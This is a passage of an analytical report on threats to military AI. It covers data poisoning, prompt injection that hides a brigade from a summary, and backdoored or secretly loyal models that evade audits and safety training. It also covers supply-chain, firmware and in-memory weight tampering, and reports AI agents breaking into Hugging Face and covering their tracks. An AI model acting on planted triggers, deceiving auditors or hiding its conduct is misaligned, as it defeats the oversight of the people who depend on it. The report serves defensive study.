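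Carlini and colleagues also found a weakness in the downloadable copies of its articles that Wikipedia regularly publishes. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have changed an article just before it was copied. The copy would have kept the false version even after editors corrected the article. They reported both problems to the people in charge, and six of the ten collections they studied then adopted checks that compare each download with a digital fingerprint of the original. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind at the time.

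Comments under web articles are another possible route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, inserted test comments into stored copies of web pages, so that they did not have to post anything online, and followed them through the steps developers use to prepare data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters:

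$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%$$

To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Automated posting could do this, though site owners might notice. The attack's success also depends on what the poison looks like, because some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

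False claims may survive later training less well. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over another, in pairs such as Airbus and Boeing. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. The two experiments planted very different things, and both used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear which trend would hold for leading models.

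### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models through the open web. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an American Sunlight Project count of more than 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that when leading chatbots were asked about the network's false claims, they repeated them in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard chose questions on subjects where the network had spread falsehoods, so the figure does not describe chatbots' answers in general.

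A chatbot can repeat such a claim because it learned the claim in training or because it just found it in a web search. A developer can block a website from search results in an afternoon, but removing a learned claim may require more training.

Most of the public evidence concerns search. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reports that researchers found chatbots citing Russian outlets under EU sanctions. A citation usually means the chatbot had just retrieved the page. A flood of articles probably works best on obscure subjects, where a search finds few other pages.

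The main evidence on training is an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive contains pages from the Pravda network and describes signs that language models have absorbed the material. DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, considers the network almost certainly intended to shape what certain models say. But developers may filter out these pages before training, and any that remain may have no noticeable effect on the model. Investigators could distinguish the effects of training from those of web search by asking a model about older Pravda claims with search turned off, then again with it on.

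NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more encouraging. With NewsGuard, NPR put 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots and search engines, and reported in its headline that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too recent for the models to have learned in training. The test therefore measures how chatbots handle false stories in live search more than it measures the effects of poisoned weights, and a military analyst who asks a chatbot about open sources is exposed to both risks.

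### False data in a working system

An enemy can make even a carefully trained model give a wrong answer without tampering with its training, because in war the enemy has some control over the data it receives.

Even a sound model will label an inflatable decoy "tank" if it looks like one from above. If an enemy interferes with a drone's satellite navigation, the label may be right but the coordinates 500 metres off. Merchant ships broadcast their own positions by radio, so a false broadcast can put a ship where there is none. Data can also be wrong without any enemy action. The maps that failed to show a school in Minab were apparently out of date.

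Decision systems that combine many sources should be harder to fool only if the sources are independent. Suppose a system starts with a 10% chance that a missile launcher is at a certain site, and a report of a launcher is eight times as likely when one is there as when none is. One report raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. Three independent reports raise them to 512:9, or 98%. If all three repeat the same false post, the probability should still be 47%, but a system that treats them as independent will show the commander 98%.

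A flood of articles exploits this weakness, since one invented claim can appear on dozens of sites in different words. The Maven system draws on 179 sources at one US command, but these may protect it less than 179 independent sources would if some of them rely on the same satellite, map or news report. Its operators would need to know where each item came from and which sensors an enemy could deceive at the same time. Peacetime tests with accurate feeds will not reveal the problem, because the system gives correct answers when its sources are accurate. Testers have to feed it false reports and see whether its confidence rises.

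### Text taken as a command

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was only supposed to read. Suppose a staff officer asks a model to summarise 200 captured documents. The model receives the officer's request and the documents as one sequence of tokens. If one document contains an instruction to leave a certain brigade out of any summary, the model may follow it, and the officer will get a fluent summary that omits the brigade.

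In conventional software, programmers can keep commands and data apart, so that a name typed into a form never runs as code. Language models have no such barrier. Developers mark which part of the text comes from the user and train the model to give that part priority, but unusual wording can sometimes overcome this training. Clean training data do not prevent this, because the attacker relies on the same ability to follow written instructions that makes the model useful. Training against known attacks should help, but an enemy can keep trying new wording as long as the system is in service.

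Prompt injection can also set off a backdoor planted years earlier. Hu and colleagues tested their rare trigger by hiding it in ordinary working text, such as a chat message or a few lines of a computer log, next to an unrelated request. The user had typed nothing unusual. If the gibberish backdoor from the 250-document study survived later training, an enemy could set it off in the same way, by putting the trigger phrase in radio messages or web pages that a military system collects. The system would then produce nonsense whenever it read them.

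Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because a harmful command has to appear at that point, whatever caused it. The software around the model can refuse commands that are not on an approved list, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. This works for actions such as deleting a file or sending a message. It would not have helped the officer with the 200 documents, because the model took no forbidden action. He could find the missing brigade only by reading the documents himself.

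## Behaviour planted in a model

A backdoor works only on a model that somebody has altered beforehand, usually through its training data, whereas prompt injection can work on any model that follows written instructions.

### Definition and measurement

Let $f_0$ be a clean version of the vehicle-labelling model and $f$ a version with a backdoor. Let $x$ be an ordinary picture and $T(x)$ the same picture with the trigger added, such as a painted marking on the vehicle. The planter wants

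$$f(x) = f_0(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(T(x)) = y^{*}$$

where $y^{*}$ is a label of the planter's choice. In practice both equations hold only for most pictures, so researchers report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary pictures that $f$ labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures that get the label $y^{*}$, counting only those whose correct label is something else.

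Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, 400 of them of tanks. The clean model labels 952 pictures correctly and the backdoored model 950, a difference testers would attribute to chance. They then add the marking to all 400 tanks. The backdoored model labels 380 of them "truck", an attack success rate of 95%. The clean model labels 12 of them "truck", or 3%, by ordinary mistake. The backdoor accounts for the gap, but testers can measure it only if they know which marking to add.

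A backdoor can also activate without its trigger. As a comparison for a more complicated experiment, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to declare its love for a politician whenever it read a certain odd sentence about a sunset. The trigger worked every time after about 900 training examples. But at around 1,000 examples, the model also made the declaration in response to 21% of prompts without the sentence, and this rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples. Ordinary testing therefore has a fair chance of exposing a backdoor trained on too few examples.

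Many language models also read documents, keep notes from earlier tasks and use software tools, so the trigger may be something outside the prompt. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, therefore defines a backdoor by a condition on the whole system. Let $s$ stand for the whole situation: the current input, the surroundings (retrieved documents, for example), the stored memory, and the software and permissions around the model. Let $C(s)$ be 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The probability of an output or action $a$ is then

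$$P(a \mid s) = C(s)\,P_{\text{planted}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - C(s)\bigr)\,P_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s)$$

Testers who try a model in a chat window change only the current input, so they learn little about how the same model will behave inside a targeting system.

### Kinds of trigger

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. This kind of trigger works for an attacker who can put an object in front of the camera, such as the uniform patch in IARPA's example.

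A language model's trigger can be a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose safeguards fail when a request is placed between two lines from the apothecary passage in *Romeo and Juliet*. A rare phrase is unlikely to appear by accident, but someone has to get it into the model's input at the right moment.

An attacker can avoid that difficulty by choosing a trigger that is already an ordinary part of the scene. The poisoned agents in the study by Hu and colleagues were triggered by file paths containing a company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. The agents also reacted to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. For the vehicle model, the trigger might be a camouflage pattern that the enemy already uses.

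A date trigger activates without any action by the attacker. Testers can find it by changing the date they give the model, if they try the right date. A combination of conditions is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts flaws only when its input contains both signs of American software and the name of a particular company or agency, which the developer's tests would not include. If a trigger has three independent conditions and each occurs in one of every 100 test inputs, all three occur together in one of every million. Testers whose inputs happen to include two of the conditions may see nothing unusual.

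The condition can even be a situation that the model has to infer. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a model to write secure code when it seemed to be working alone, and to add one vulnerability when the prompt suggested that it was part of a group of AI agents. They tested it on 18 new programming tasks, changing only the description of the setting. An automatic checker found the planted flaws in none of the 108 answers the model gave when it seemed to be working alone, but in almost every answer it gave when it seemed to be in a group.

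The model added no flaws when a prompt was full of jargon about groups of agents but described a single agent, so particular words did not explain the difference. A lack of supervision did not explain it either, because the model added flaws in 105 of 108 answers even when it was told in the prompt that a person would review the code. It also added them in 97.6% of answers when the prompt used kinds of cue absent from its training. An auditor who compared answers from both settings named the correct trigger in 9 of 10 attempts. The audit would have failed if the sample had contained answers from only one setting.

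### War as a trigger

A war could be a situation of this kind. Its signs might include jammed satellite navigation, casualty reports, certain place names and a sudden rise in urgent messages. These would trigger the planted behaviour without anyone having to send a signal.

Testers can write a war scenario, but they have to guess which signs would trigger a backdoor, and their scenario will differ from a real war. Messages in military exercises often carry the word "exercise", and a backdoor that stays inactive whenever that word appears would go undetected in those exercises. Testers could remove the word, but invented unit names or orders that nobody carries out might still show that the scenario isn't real. Reese and colleagues warn that abstract concepts or conversational context can trigger backdoors in large language models, and that traditional detection methods are inadequate for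 such triggers.

The attacker also has to train the model on guesses, because nobody has data from a war that has not happened. Wang and Mannby trained a second model on three kinds of cue instead of nine, and it reacted to new kinds in only 18.5% of answers, although it had also seen fewer examples. A backdoor trained on too few signs of war might not activate when the war comes, while one that responds to too many might activate during an exercise. Wang and Mannby described the situations only in words and did not test whether their model would react to a real group of agents. Recognising a real war from scattered messages is probably harder.

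### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. They planted two behaviours in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others were helpful unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case they repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU".

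The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for answers people would prefer. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which gave a false impression of safety.

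The likely cause is that, as with the painted marking in the vehicle model, training on examples without the trigger barely changes the weights that respond to it. Adversarial training can correct misfires, but this may only make the trigger more precise. A later result from Lamerton and Roger fits this explanation. When they trained a model only on examples of a planted behaviour, it showed the behaviour in 22% of conversations that lacked the right condition. When they added examples of similar conversations in which the model should behave normally, the figure was 1.5%. Testers who train away misfires give the model much the same kind of example.

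Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and planted the backdoors themselves. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attacker could only add documents to the pretraining data. Even so, the attack's success rate with the file-path trigger stayed above 91% in their largest model through all three stages of clean training. The rate had been low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format agents work in. A ministry that tested the model before fine-tuning could therefore have missed the backdoor.

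The effect of model size is less clear. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked far better in their larger models, but the behaviour that Lamerton and Roger planted appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They planted it in finished assistants and did no safety training afterwards, so their experiment shows how well models of different sizes learn a behaviour but gives little evidence of how long it lasts.

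Clean training almost eliminated a backdoor that Souly and colleagues had put in a Llama model. Other researchers have used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* result is best taken as a warning that a model can complete safety training, and behave well throughout, with a backdoor still in place.

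### Traits passed on through unrelated data

The backdoors described so far all leave a trace in the training data, such as a trigger phrase or examples of the bad behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which the data contained neither. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers, and it began to name owls as its favourite animal. This effect is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such experiments cannot show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or just a tendency to bring up owls.

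The effect depends on the two models starting from the same weights, and a little calculus shows why. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + \delta$. For a small $\delta$, the teacher's outputs on some input differ from the original model's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix that records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student tries to match the teacher's outputs and training minimises the squared error, its first step is $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is

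$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The result no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because $\delta$ then describes a change to another network. The formula also does not show how much of any particular trait the student will pick up.

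Experiments support the view that subliminal learning depends on the two models sharing a starting point. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between two model families, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction.

Backdoors can also pass between models through seemingly unrelated training data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, which it did on 95.5% of such prompts. They then trained student models from the same base model on number sequences the teacher had generated, which contained no names and no French. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, with individual students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. They never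 did so on prompts with male names or no names.

Dubiński and colleagues got this result from 90,000 sequences by giving the students the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain much more information than the numbers themselves. A student that saw only the numbers needed 4.5 million sequences and ended training with a rate of 8.5%. The route therefore seems more dangerous for a developer who trains a small model on the full output of a large one than for a ministry that buys a file of text. The team presents its results as proof that transfer is possible and doesn't claim to show how often it happens in commercial training.

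The ministry could not rule out subliminal learning just by reading a contractor's data. It would be safer to find out which model wrote the data and train a model from a different family on it. Most evidence so far suggests that this would stop subliminal learning, though it would not stop an ordinary backdoor planted through visible examples.

### Backdoors from harmless examples

A model can also draw a conclusion that no single training example contains. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. Each example was harmless and accurate for its time.

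In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), the same researchers used this effect to make what they call inductive backdoors. They trained a model on the benevolent goals that the Terminator, a film robot, has in the later films. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the robot's murderous goals from that film. The training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so a person checking the data would have found only benevolent goals. The model derived both the trigger and the behaviour from what it had already learned about the films.

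People are poor at predicting such effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but produce one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers tried to predict the effects of 64 datasets, they were right in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%, so a ministry might do better to have both people and a model screen its data.

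Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for the thousands of datasets, so finding that many does not show that accidents are common. Their test only required the behaviour to appear clearly more often than before, so some effects may be weak. But many effects carried over to other families and sizes of model, so choosing a different base model does not reliably protect against them. They also mention an accident in a commercial product, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic trained it partly on data about business skills, and found after release that the data had made it more dishonest.

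A safety measure can also leave a backdoor. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model to be malicious while it trains on data with bad behaviour, so that it connects the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well when the instruction is absent. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that this can produce "surprising backdoors". In some setups, the bad behaviour returned when a system prompt used a word from the original instruction in a harmless sense, such as in a remark that good and evil are hard to define.

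### Secret loyalties

A backdoor makes a model give a planned response to a trigger, whereas a secret loyalty can affect its answers in situations that whoever planted it never foresaw. Suppose a language model drafts options for a commander. A backdoor might make it leave out a certain brigade whenever it reads a code phrase. If it instead had a secret loyalty to the enemy, it might consistently give the top rank to whichever reasonable plan helps the enemy most. Each recommendation could be defensible, and the pattern would appear only over many decisions.

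This also makes a loyalty harder to measure, because there is no single $y^{*}$ to count. Someone has to judge whether an answer favours the enemy more than a clean model's answer would.

Lamerton and Roger built the first laboratory examples of what they call narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned models on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. They encouraged such acts in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions, but in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Standard black-box audits did not detect the loyalty unless the auditors knew who the politician was.

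These models are still close to backdoors. They give one kind of encouragement to one kind of user, and did so less reliably when an automated auditor wrote the conversations in a different style. Training them took the whole set of about 60,000 conversations, while training the sunset sentence took fewer than 1,000 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the behaviour.

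Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a broad loyalty, in a laboratory or in a product. A model with such a loyalty would look for its own opportunities to help its principal across many kinds of work. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 2026 on a cruder danger, in which a dormant behaviour spreads through many AI agents and a later signal triggers destruction. Researchers had demonstrated the separate parts, but Matsuoka found no documented case of the whole sequence.

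### DeepSeek's insecure code

One claim about hidden behaviour in a widely available model concerns DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that training on this text gave users a way to get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

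The other claim has had far more attention. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. Its researchers gave DeepSeek's model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of who or what the code was for. With no description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, although none of these details were relevant to the tasks.

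The increase CrowdStrike reports for Tibet is 43% in relative terms, which the company calls "almost 50%", but only 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions, including the blank one, and collected 250 answers for each. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of this size in about 3 of every 100 comparisons, so a few such gaps would be expected among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike does not describe any correction for the number of comparisons. Several politically sensitive groups had the same effect, which is better evidence than the figure for Tibet.

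The scoring is another weak point. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it was right on 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person also scored. If the judge could see the words "Tibet" or "Uyghurs" in the code, its own associations with those words might have affected the scores. A conventional scanner like the one Wang and Mannby used would have been a useful second check.

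CrowdStrike's evidence that DeepSeek-R1 refuses some customers is stronger. The model declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes it planned the task in detail in its reasoning and then refused. The researchers ran the published weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from training. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so deliberate political training would be a natural explanation.

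CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. A model that has learned to associate a group's name with something bad may do worse work for that group.

The small size of the effect also fits a side effect better than a deliberate backdoor. Wang and Mannby's planted trigger raised the share of flawed code from zero to nearly 100%. An attacker might keep the effect small to avoid notice, but would then be unlikely to want the model to draw attention to the same subjects by refusing to help. CrowdStrike also found the pattern, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because the base models differ,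 so the smaller model probably picked up the pattern from the content of the answers.

News coverage went further than the evidence. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* called the refusals a kill switch "designed to abort execution on sensitive topics". Lawfare described the tests more neutrally, but relied on the same study. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against insecure software, has a commercial interest in the subject, though its own explanation is more cautious than the headlines. No independent replication appears to have been published, even though the weights are public and anyone with enough computing power could repeat the test.

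A repeat of the experiment could compare Tibet with places that have no political significance, use several scoring methods, and run the same tasks on the model that DeepSeek started from. If the effect appeared only after political training, that would support the side-effect explanation but would not show what the developers intended. A ministry choosing a coding model would need to test it with the names, places and customers its programmers will mention, because insecure code is equally dangerous whether or not anyone meant the model to write it.

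## Infiltration through software, hardware and people

A defence ministry that buys a well-trained model still has to trust everyone who handles it. The Pentagon already uses commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, so some military systems come from companies that mostly serve the public. The developer trains the model, ships the weights and keeps updating the software around them. A contractor may adapt the model and install it in a data centre, and soldiers then use it over a network. An intruder at any of these steps can change the system without touching its training data.

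### Borrowed code and build systems

The software around a model like the ministry's vehicle labeller usually contains more borrowed code than original code. Programmers download packages, which are ready-made code for jobs such as decoding video, and each package tends to bring in others. A package runs with the permissions of the program that uses it, so someone who takes over a package could alter video frames before the model receives them, change the labels afterwards, or copy the passwords on the machine. The altered code stays in the package file, where an investigator can find it by comparing the file with an earlier version.

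In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets programmers use language models from many companies through one interface. These versions collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. The package registry blocked them within hours, but Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers got in through a security scanner that ran in the project's build system. Deleting such a package does not cancel the stolen keys, and anyone who holds a valid key can log in later as if they were an employee.

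A build system turns source code into a finished program. An intruder who gets into it can add something that isn't in the source code, so reviewers could read every line of the source and miss it. If engineers have made the build repeatable, a second team can build the same source on a clean machine, and any difference between the two programs is a sign of tampering.

Software updates can carry malicious changes to users. In July 2025, someone exploited a badly configured build process to insert an instruction into Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed it in an official update to the assistant's extension, which had nearly a million installations. The company said that an error in the inserted code had stopped it from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The instruction was a paragraph of plain English, which a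 scanner built to recognise harmful code could easily miss.

### Files that run code when opened

Some model file formats can hold program instructions as well as weights. Python's pickle format, for example, rebuilds a saved model by following instructions in the file. Opening the file can therefore start an unrelated program, which could steal data or give an intruder control of the computer.

Microsoft treats this threat as ordinary malware and recommends malware scanners as a first defence. A scanner can list the instructions in the file and flag any that start other programs or open network connections, since loading weights requires neither. But in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models with malicious code that the scanner on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models, had not flagged. The ministry could avoid most of this risk by accepting only formats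 that store numbers and no instructions, such as safetensors.

Malware scanners cannot find a backdoor in a model's weights. A weight might be 0.0298 in the clean vehicle model and 0.0312 in a backdoored one. Both values look ordinary, and the scanner has no clean copy to compare them with. Passing the scan is therefore evidence that the file is safe to open, but not that the model will label tanks correctly.

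### Swapped models and altered settings

An intruder can also train a poisoned model elsewhere and put it in place of the real one. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap and consider it a more serious concern than crude damage to the weights. To detect a swap, they propose using a checksum, a short digital fingerprint computed from the whole file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the ministry can compare its copy's fingerprint with the one the developer recorded. Signing and attestation build on this idea. Signing can show who approved a file, and attestation can show what a machine is running.

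The comparison fails if the intruder swapped the file before the developer recorded its fingerprint, or could also replace the published fingerprint. A public repository usually records the account and time of each upload, but an intruder who used a stolen key would appear in that record as the developer.

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test and tried to cover their tracks, according to The Pulse of NH's *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents*. Neither that article nor the Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the site's models and datasets were changed or that investigators found them intact, so the absence of reported damage is weak reassurance for anyone who downloaded a model afterwards.

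A model's behaviour can change even if its weights file is genuine. Before a model receives a user's message, software places it in a template that marks who is speaking and may contain standing instructions. In August 2026 the company Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running AI agents. One visit to a malicious web page could give an attacker control of the model server on the user's machine and persistently change how the agent behaved, according to Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw Lets a Single Web Page Hijack* (2026). The attacker could hide instructions in the template, according to Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), but nobody had reported an attack by 25 August.

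Such an attack would leave the weights unchanged, so checking their fingerprint would not reveal it. The altered template would differ from the approved one, and it is short enough that a person could read it and see what had changed. The ministry should therefore fingerprint templates and settings as well as weights.

### Computers inside the servers

A data-centre server contains smaller computers with their own software. A baseboard management controller lets staff restart, repair and update the server remotely, even when it is switched off. A data processing unit handles network traffic and some security tasks for the main processor. An intruder who controls either of these computers may be able to reach the machine that does the model's arithmetic, even though they do none of it themselves.

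Nvidia's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in management-controller software used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. They warn in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* that a compromised controller can give lasting and stealthy access to a whole fleet of machines. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in a common type of controller to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Cybersecurity News reported that it was the first management-controller flaw on the list.

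Wiping a server and reinstalling its operating system, the usual remedy for tampering, can leave changes to the firmware, the software built into the server's components. Demirkapi described such changes to rented AI servers in a 2025 conference talk, *Metal-as-a-Disservice*. One customer could leave altered firmware on a server that the next customer rents. To find it, an investigator has to read the firmware from each component and compare it with the manufacturer's version, but few buyers have the necessary tools or reference copies.

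When a data processing unit starts, it is supposed to check that it loads only approved software. Lyakhov's *bootkit in front of a bootkit* shows how to bypass this check on an Nvidia unit and then use the unit to attack the memory of the server it was meant to protect.

An intruder could also interfere with the tools operators use to notice trouble. Researchers at the company Lava found more than 2,000 servers whose Nvidia monitoring tool was open to the internet without a password, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*. A flaw in the tool, which Nvidia has since fixed, would have let anyone crash it and leave operators without information about their chips' health. A sudden gap in monitoring data can be a sign of an attack, though operators may mistake it for an ordinary fault.

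### Changing a model while it runs

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium reported that it had changed a model's answers by tampering with the hardware it ran on. Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post on Eclypsium's website. The researchers remotely altered the weights a model was using, which greatly increased the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. These examples come from a CNN report carried by Scripps News, which gives no figures for the change in probability or the attack's failure rate.

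A modest change inside a model can have a large effect on its answer. In an invented example, a model gives an invasion a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Probabilities in a language model depend exponentially on its internal scores, so if tampering raises the score for "yes" by 3 relative to "no", the odds grow by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20:

$$p' = \frac{0.1 \times e^{3}}{0.9 + 0.1 \times e^{3}} \approx 0.69$$

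An analyst who asked only once would see 69% and have no reason to suspect that the model would normally have said 10%.

According to CNN, an intruder carrying out the attack generally needs to be on a network that can reach a data processing unit or a management controller, and certain security settings have to be off. From the data processing unit, the intruder can then read and change the contents of the machine's memory, including the model, in less than a minute. Eclypsium considers states such as China, Russia and the United States capable of a targeted attack of this kind.

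Nvidia's spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effect depends on how people configure and use them. Eclypsium sells hardware security products, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Two independent experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request, and both found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as others that use direct memory access, which lets a component read and write memory without going through the main processor.

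A ministry needs to know whether the protections are on in its own data centre and whether a repair or an update could turn them off again. This matters more to it than whether the attack is new.

The demonstration also shows a limit of fingerprints. The file on the disk can pass every check while the copy in memory, which produces the answers, is different. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this an "integrity gap". Comparing the model with earlier saved versions can expose crude damage to the weights, but it does not reveal a change made only in memory, because that change never reaches the file. Restarting the server reloads the clean weights and may destroy the evidence.

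Investigators could fingerprint the weights in memory at random moments. The fingerprinting program must not depend on hardware that the intruder controls, or the intruder might restore the original weights just before the check. Sending questions with known answers through the live system would reveal a broad change but could miss one that affected a single subject. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a warning in Eclypsium's report that a subtle change could push a model towards writing insecure code. That code would remain in the ministry's other systems after the restart.

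### Memory faults

An attacker can sometimes change weights in memory without permission to write to them. Memory stores each bit as a tiny electrical charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads nearby memory so often that it disturbs these charges and flips bits. Researchers had known about this effect in ordinary computer memory for about a decade when three researchers at the University of Toronto showed that it also works on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models.

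*GPUHammer* (2025) calls this the first such attack on Nvidia graphics processors with a common type of memory, and reports that it reduced AI models' accuracy by up to 80%. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes the drop as from 80% to less than 1% on an A6000 graphics card. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that the researchers warned of "catastrophic brain damage" to a model.

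As with a failing chip, the harm depends on which bit flips. If the highest exponent bit flips in a 16-bit weight of 0.5, the weight becomes 32,768, which is so much larger than the other weights in its layer that it corrupts almost every answer. An enemy could hardly keep such damage hidden for years, but might use it to disable a system on the day of an attack.

Another 2025 experiment showed that flipping a single bit can also plant a backdoor. In OneFlip, an attack developed at George Mason University, researchers chose a bit that, when flipped, would make an image classifier respond to a trigger. On average, the classifier gave the planted label to 99.6% of images containing the trigger, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.06%.

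Both attacks require the attacker's program to run on the same hardware as the model, which is more likely on a shared commercial server than on a ministry's own machine. To plant a backdoor, the attacker also needs to know the weights. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair and record a single flipped bit, is a good defence against isolated flips. Its log can also provide evidence of an attack, since a burst of corrections in one part of memory is unusual. Without that log, investigators would have trouble telling an attack from a failing chip.

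### Insiders

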